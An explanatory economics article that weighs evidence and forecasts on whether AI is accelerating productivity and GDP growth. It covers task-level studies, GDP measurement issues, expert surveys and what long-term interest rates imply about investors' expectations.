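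The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports solid growth in labour productivity but only modest growth in total factor productivity (TFP). So part of the gain in labour productivity came from giving workers more equipment, or from using equipment and people more intensively. AI may still have contributed, since AI servers are equipment, but a broad improvement in how people work is a less likely explanation.

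Soto and colleagues sorted US industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but this was also true before generative AI. The gap has not clearly widened since, as it should have if AI were behind the productivity gain.

A rough estimate of AI's effect on growth so far depends on how much people use it and how much labour it saves. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, people did 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026. If AI halved the labour needed for that work, it would save 0.7% of all labour. With labour receiving 60% of income, this saving would raise output by about 0.4%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The St. Louis Fed's survey implies wider use. At least a fifth of workers used AI for more than 40% of their tasks, which is at least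 8% of all tasks if everyone's tasks count equally. If AI cut the labour for those tasks by a fifth, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

A plausible range for the gain from using AI is 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year, though the inputs to this estimate are weak. Even the top of that range is less than half of the rise in productivity growth.

### Large gains on tasks, small gains in firms

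Studies of individual workers find much larger effects. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed about 5,200 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant helped agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most, and the best agents gained almost nothing. Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three trials, covering almost 4,900 developers, that offered an AI coding assistant to a randomly chosen group. Many did not take up the offer, but for those who did, the assistant increased completed tasks by an estimated 26%, with a wide margin of error. Both studies tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so today's AI might have larger effects.

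Firms report much smaller effects. The blog post *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in early 2026. More than 80% said AI had changed neither productivity nor employment at their firm in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year.

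These results are compatible. If programming takes half of a developer's week, doing it 26% faster raises the developer's total output by about 11%. If developers earn 2% of national income and all of them start using such a tool, national output gets a one-time rise of about 0.2%. The gain could be smaller, because finished code may have to wait for review before customers can use it, and support agents who finish early may not take on more work. Firms also pay for training and reorganisation before they see any benefit.

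### Whether GDP would show an acceleration

Real GDP weights each product's growth by its share of spending, so the official figures reflect Baumol's cost disease. Computers, for example, have improved enormously but account for a smaller share of US income than they did in the late 1990s.

When some goods get much cheaper, measured output growth depends heavily on which prices are used to calculate it. In an economy that spends 10% of its income on computing and 90% on everything else, computing output could rise a hundredfold while output of everything else stays the same and computing's share of spending falls to 1%.

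| Prices used to add up output | Measured output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Prices from the start | 10.9 times |
| Prices from the end | 1.01 times |
| Prices updated continually as the share falls | 1.2 times |

The United States uses a method close to the one in the last row. That row's result of 1.2 is sensible, because a hundredfold increase in computing is worth much less than a tenfold increase in everything. Under this method, though, GDP could grow slowly while AI systems and the machines they run multiplied rapidly. That slow growth would not be a flaw in the statistics if the other 90% of the economy really had not improved.

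Other problems are measurement errors. Accountants might use AI to prepare the same tax returns at half the price. If statisticians miss the price cut, they will conclude from the lower revenue that output has halved. The price of AI is also hard to track, because a newer model may cost more per word but need fewer words to do the same job. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to National Memo, after falling for decades. If chips improved by more than the official quality adjustment allows, real investment grew faster than the figures show.

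Statisticians also can't track a new product's price until it exists, so they miss the benefit of its arrival. Free services barely count toward GDP. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month. That is about $1 billion a year, or a few thousandths of a percent of GDP, although more than half of adults under 65 use generative AI. Even if each of those roughly 110 million users would have paid $50 a month, the missing value would be about 0.2% of GDP, which is too little to hide explosive growth.

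Charles Jones and Philip Trammell have proposed watching a different number, the *value of a statistical life*. This is what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, divided by the reduction. If people typically pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, the figure Jones uses for the United States. They reason that people would pay more to stay alive if life became much better, even if the improvement came from free or new products that GDP misses.

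Economists usually estimate this measure from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and the estimates vary widely. It is also in dollars, so an excellent new product can lower it by giving people something better than safety to spend money on. The measure could reveal a very large improvement in living standards, but probably not a change of a few percent.

### Which forecasts the figures rule out

The figures are already evidence against the fastest predictions, such as the dates in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation. GATE's default prediction of 23% world growth in 2027 would require the growth rate to rise about sevenfold almost immediately.

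More moderate forecasts are harder to tell apart. According to BMO, the US Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in high estimates. Its estimates assume wide adoption, so the full gain need not be visible by 2026. In the May version of Jones's slow simulation, income is only 4% above its old trend in 2040, even though growth keeps accelerating for decades afterwards.

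Productivity growth is also erratic. Suppose it typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points in any one year, and economists accept a change as real only if it is at least twice the likely error. They could then confirm a lasting rise of 3 points after about one year, but a rise of 1 point would take nine years and a rise of half a point 36 years. In the 1990s, economists recognised a surge in productivity only once it was well under way. The San Francisco Fed sees some resemblance between today's mixed figures and those of the early 1990s.

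Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Replacing people with machines would lower the share, but it was already falling long before generative AI, so the new low is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

Industry figures could give an earlier signal than national totals, because the least affected industries don't dilute them. If productivity began to grow faster in finance, software and professional services than in other industries, that would be good evidence that AI was raising growth, but weaker evidence of lasting acceleration. A one-time reorganisation that made the economy 10% more productive over five years would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth, but only during those years. For the first few years, it would look much like the start of a feedback loop.

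## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

Most economists who study current AI expect it to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. Some people in the AI industry expect total growth of 10% to 30% a year or more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles many of these forecasts. The table combines some of them with other predictions, including those from a survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario.

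| Author and date | What is forecast | Horizon | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Addition to US TFP growth | 10 years | at most 0.07 points a year | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Addition to productivity growth | 10 years | 0.7 to 1.3 points a year | AI affects more tasks, or resembles electricity or computers |
| OECD, 2025 | Addition to labour productivity growth, US and UK | 10 years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Speed of adoption |
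| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Addition to US labour productivity growth | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 points a year | AI could do up to a quarter of current work |
| Eight official and private forecasters, 2025–26 | US GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 1.9% to 2.1% a year | Recent trends mostly continue |
| White House budget office, 2025 | US GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2.8% a year | Stronger growth than the other forecasters expect |
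| Economists in Karger and colleagues, 2025–26 | US GDP growth | 2045–2049 | 2.5% a year | AI spreads slowly |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Output growth | about 20 years | 18% a year | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Output growth | around 2030 | possibly 30% a year or more | Automated researchers automate everything else |
| Davidson, 2021 | Chance of explosive growth | by 2100 | above 10% | AI replaces labour in production and research |
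| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | before 2028 | 35% to 65% | AI keeps speeding up AI research, and nobody deliberately slows it |

The last row forecasts AI's abilities, not growth. To predict growth from it, we would also need to know how quickly firms adopt such AI and how much physical work robots can do. Some people expect very capable AI without an economic boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

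People who work at AI companies have an incentive to forecast high growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. People who build growth models do not always believe the results. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next decade, even though the model produces such growth with some reasonable inputs.

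### How Acemoglu and Aghion disagree

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. By his estimates, AI could help with about 20% of US tasks, and firms will find it profitable to use for 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. It cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%. If labour is 57% of total costs, the productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.007.

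The April 2024 draft of Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, and Acemoglu later lowered this to 0.66%. The estimated effect on GDP is larger because firms also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method but read the evidence on each input differently. Their median estimate was 0.68 points of TFP growth *a year*, nearly ten times as much. A 40% saving on 30% of all tasks, for example, would produce a gain of that size. They also calculated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if its boost matched that of computers in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the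 discovery of new ideas.

The 4.6% figure already looks low. The St. Louis Fed's survey implies that American workers use AI for at least 8% of their tasks, although Korinek and colleagues put the share of work done with AI at 1.4%. The method is reasonable for small savings but not for full automation. If AI did every task with no labour cost, it would give a one-time gain of 57%. It also leaves out machines that build more machines or do research.

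### What experts expect if AI becomes very capable

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

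In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but the scenario does not specify how widely firms use it.

| Group | Growth in 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
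|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

*Median forecasts of annual US GDP growth.*

The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, because most of the years from 2025 to 2029 would pass before the very capable AI existed. Even 15 years after AI surpassed people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. The same economists expect output per hour to grow 4% a year by then. The growth equation from the section on weak links could produce that 4% if σ were 0.3, people improved by 0.5% a year, and machines took over about 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year. That rate of automation is not much higher than the 1.7% Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past.

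The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay of several years, but weaker reasons to expect growth of 3.5% two decades later. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the historical growth figures that the survey displayed prominently. The sample could also be unrepresentative, since only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

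### Whether they disagree about AI or economics

Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. But the economists in Karger and colleagues' study disagreed mainly about how much growth a given level of AI would bring. About 84% of the variation in their forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 came from each economist's own uncertainty, and almost all of the rest came from this disagreement. Only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely each level of AI was.

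The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, the difference between 6.7% and 20% changes the overall growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by almost four points. So disagreement about AI matters little among people who expect modest effects from it, but could matter a great deal between them and people who expect explosive growth.

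Respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI. Those whose expectations differed from the rapid scenario usually expected faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about how fast robotics will advance.

Other surveys show how much the wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, economists judged whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in growth. Someone could agree with that statement whether they expected 3% growth or 30%.

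### What interest rates should show

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more reliable than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to speed up growth greatly, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. The standard formula is approximately

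i = ρ + θg

Here i is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is one, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Suppose θ is one and consumption will grow 30% next year. A dollar will then be worth 1/1.3 as much as it is today, so people will lend a dollar only if they get at least $1.30 back. Adding a ρ of 1% brings the interest rate to about 31%. With 2% growth, it would be about 3%.

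Expecting AI to kill everyone also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. A 5% annual chance of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the interest rate.

In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year. Chow and colleagues, in their original post, concluded from similarly low rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

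However, low interest rates do not rule out a modest chance of explosive growth. A bond's price is an average over possible futures. If growth explodes, a dollar in 30 years will be worth almost nothing, so the price depends mainly on the futures where growth stays normal. The table assumes growth is 2% for ten years and then either stays there or jumps to 30%, with θ = 1 and ρ = 1%.

| Chance investors give to the jump | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
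|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.4 percentage points to interest rates. Nobody could detect that from the level of rates alone, because setting θ to two raises the rate the formula gives for normal growth from 3% to 5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect explosive growth within a couple of decades, but weak evidence about whether they give it a small chance.

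### Why rates might fall instead

The formula treats everyone as one average person. If the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares in it, other people may expect to become poorer and want to save more. In Caleb Maresca's model of such an economy, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that rates could instead rise to 10–16%. In that model, households compete to build wealth before AI arrives because richer households will control more of the automated labour. Whether interest rates rise or fall therefore depends on who will own AI and what people can do about it beforehand.

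The kind of growth matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that if AI brings new products, such as a cure for ageing, instead of more of the same goods, an extra dollar might be worth more in the future, giving people a reason to save.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied how bond yields changed around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

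Under the standard formula with θ at two, the average fall implies that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points. The fall could also mean that they thought extinction, or a world where nothing is scarce, had become slightly less likely. But good news about AI could lower yields in other ways, such as by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. Thirty releases is a small sample, although the pattern held in tests that removed up to three of them. The study is decent evidence that investors follow AI progress, but it does not show whether they expect faster growth.

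### The assumptions that matter most

Growth forecasts differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how quickly machines will take over tasks. The growth equation from the section on weak links gives an upper limit on growth in output per worker, assuming people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Upper limit with σ = 0.3 | Upper limit with σ = 0.6 |
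|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, close to Acemoglu's assumption | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1.7%, as in the past | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 8%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | 12% | 21% |
| 20% | 29% | 51% |

The limit rises more than twentyfold from the first row to the last, but by at most three quarters when σ doubles. Acemoglu's forecast is far below even the limit in the first row because it assumes that AI does the tasks it takes over only somewhat more cheaply than people, whereas the equation allows machines to do unlimited amounts of those tasks.

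How long fast growth can last depends more on whether machines eventually take over every essential task.

The returns to research, r, have little effect on forecasts for the next decade but a large effect on later ones, because they help determine whether growth keeps accelerating. Two people who agree about growth in 2035 could therefore expect very different growth in 2060.
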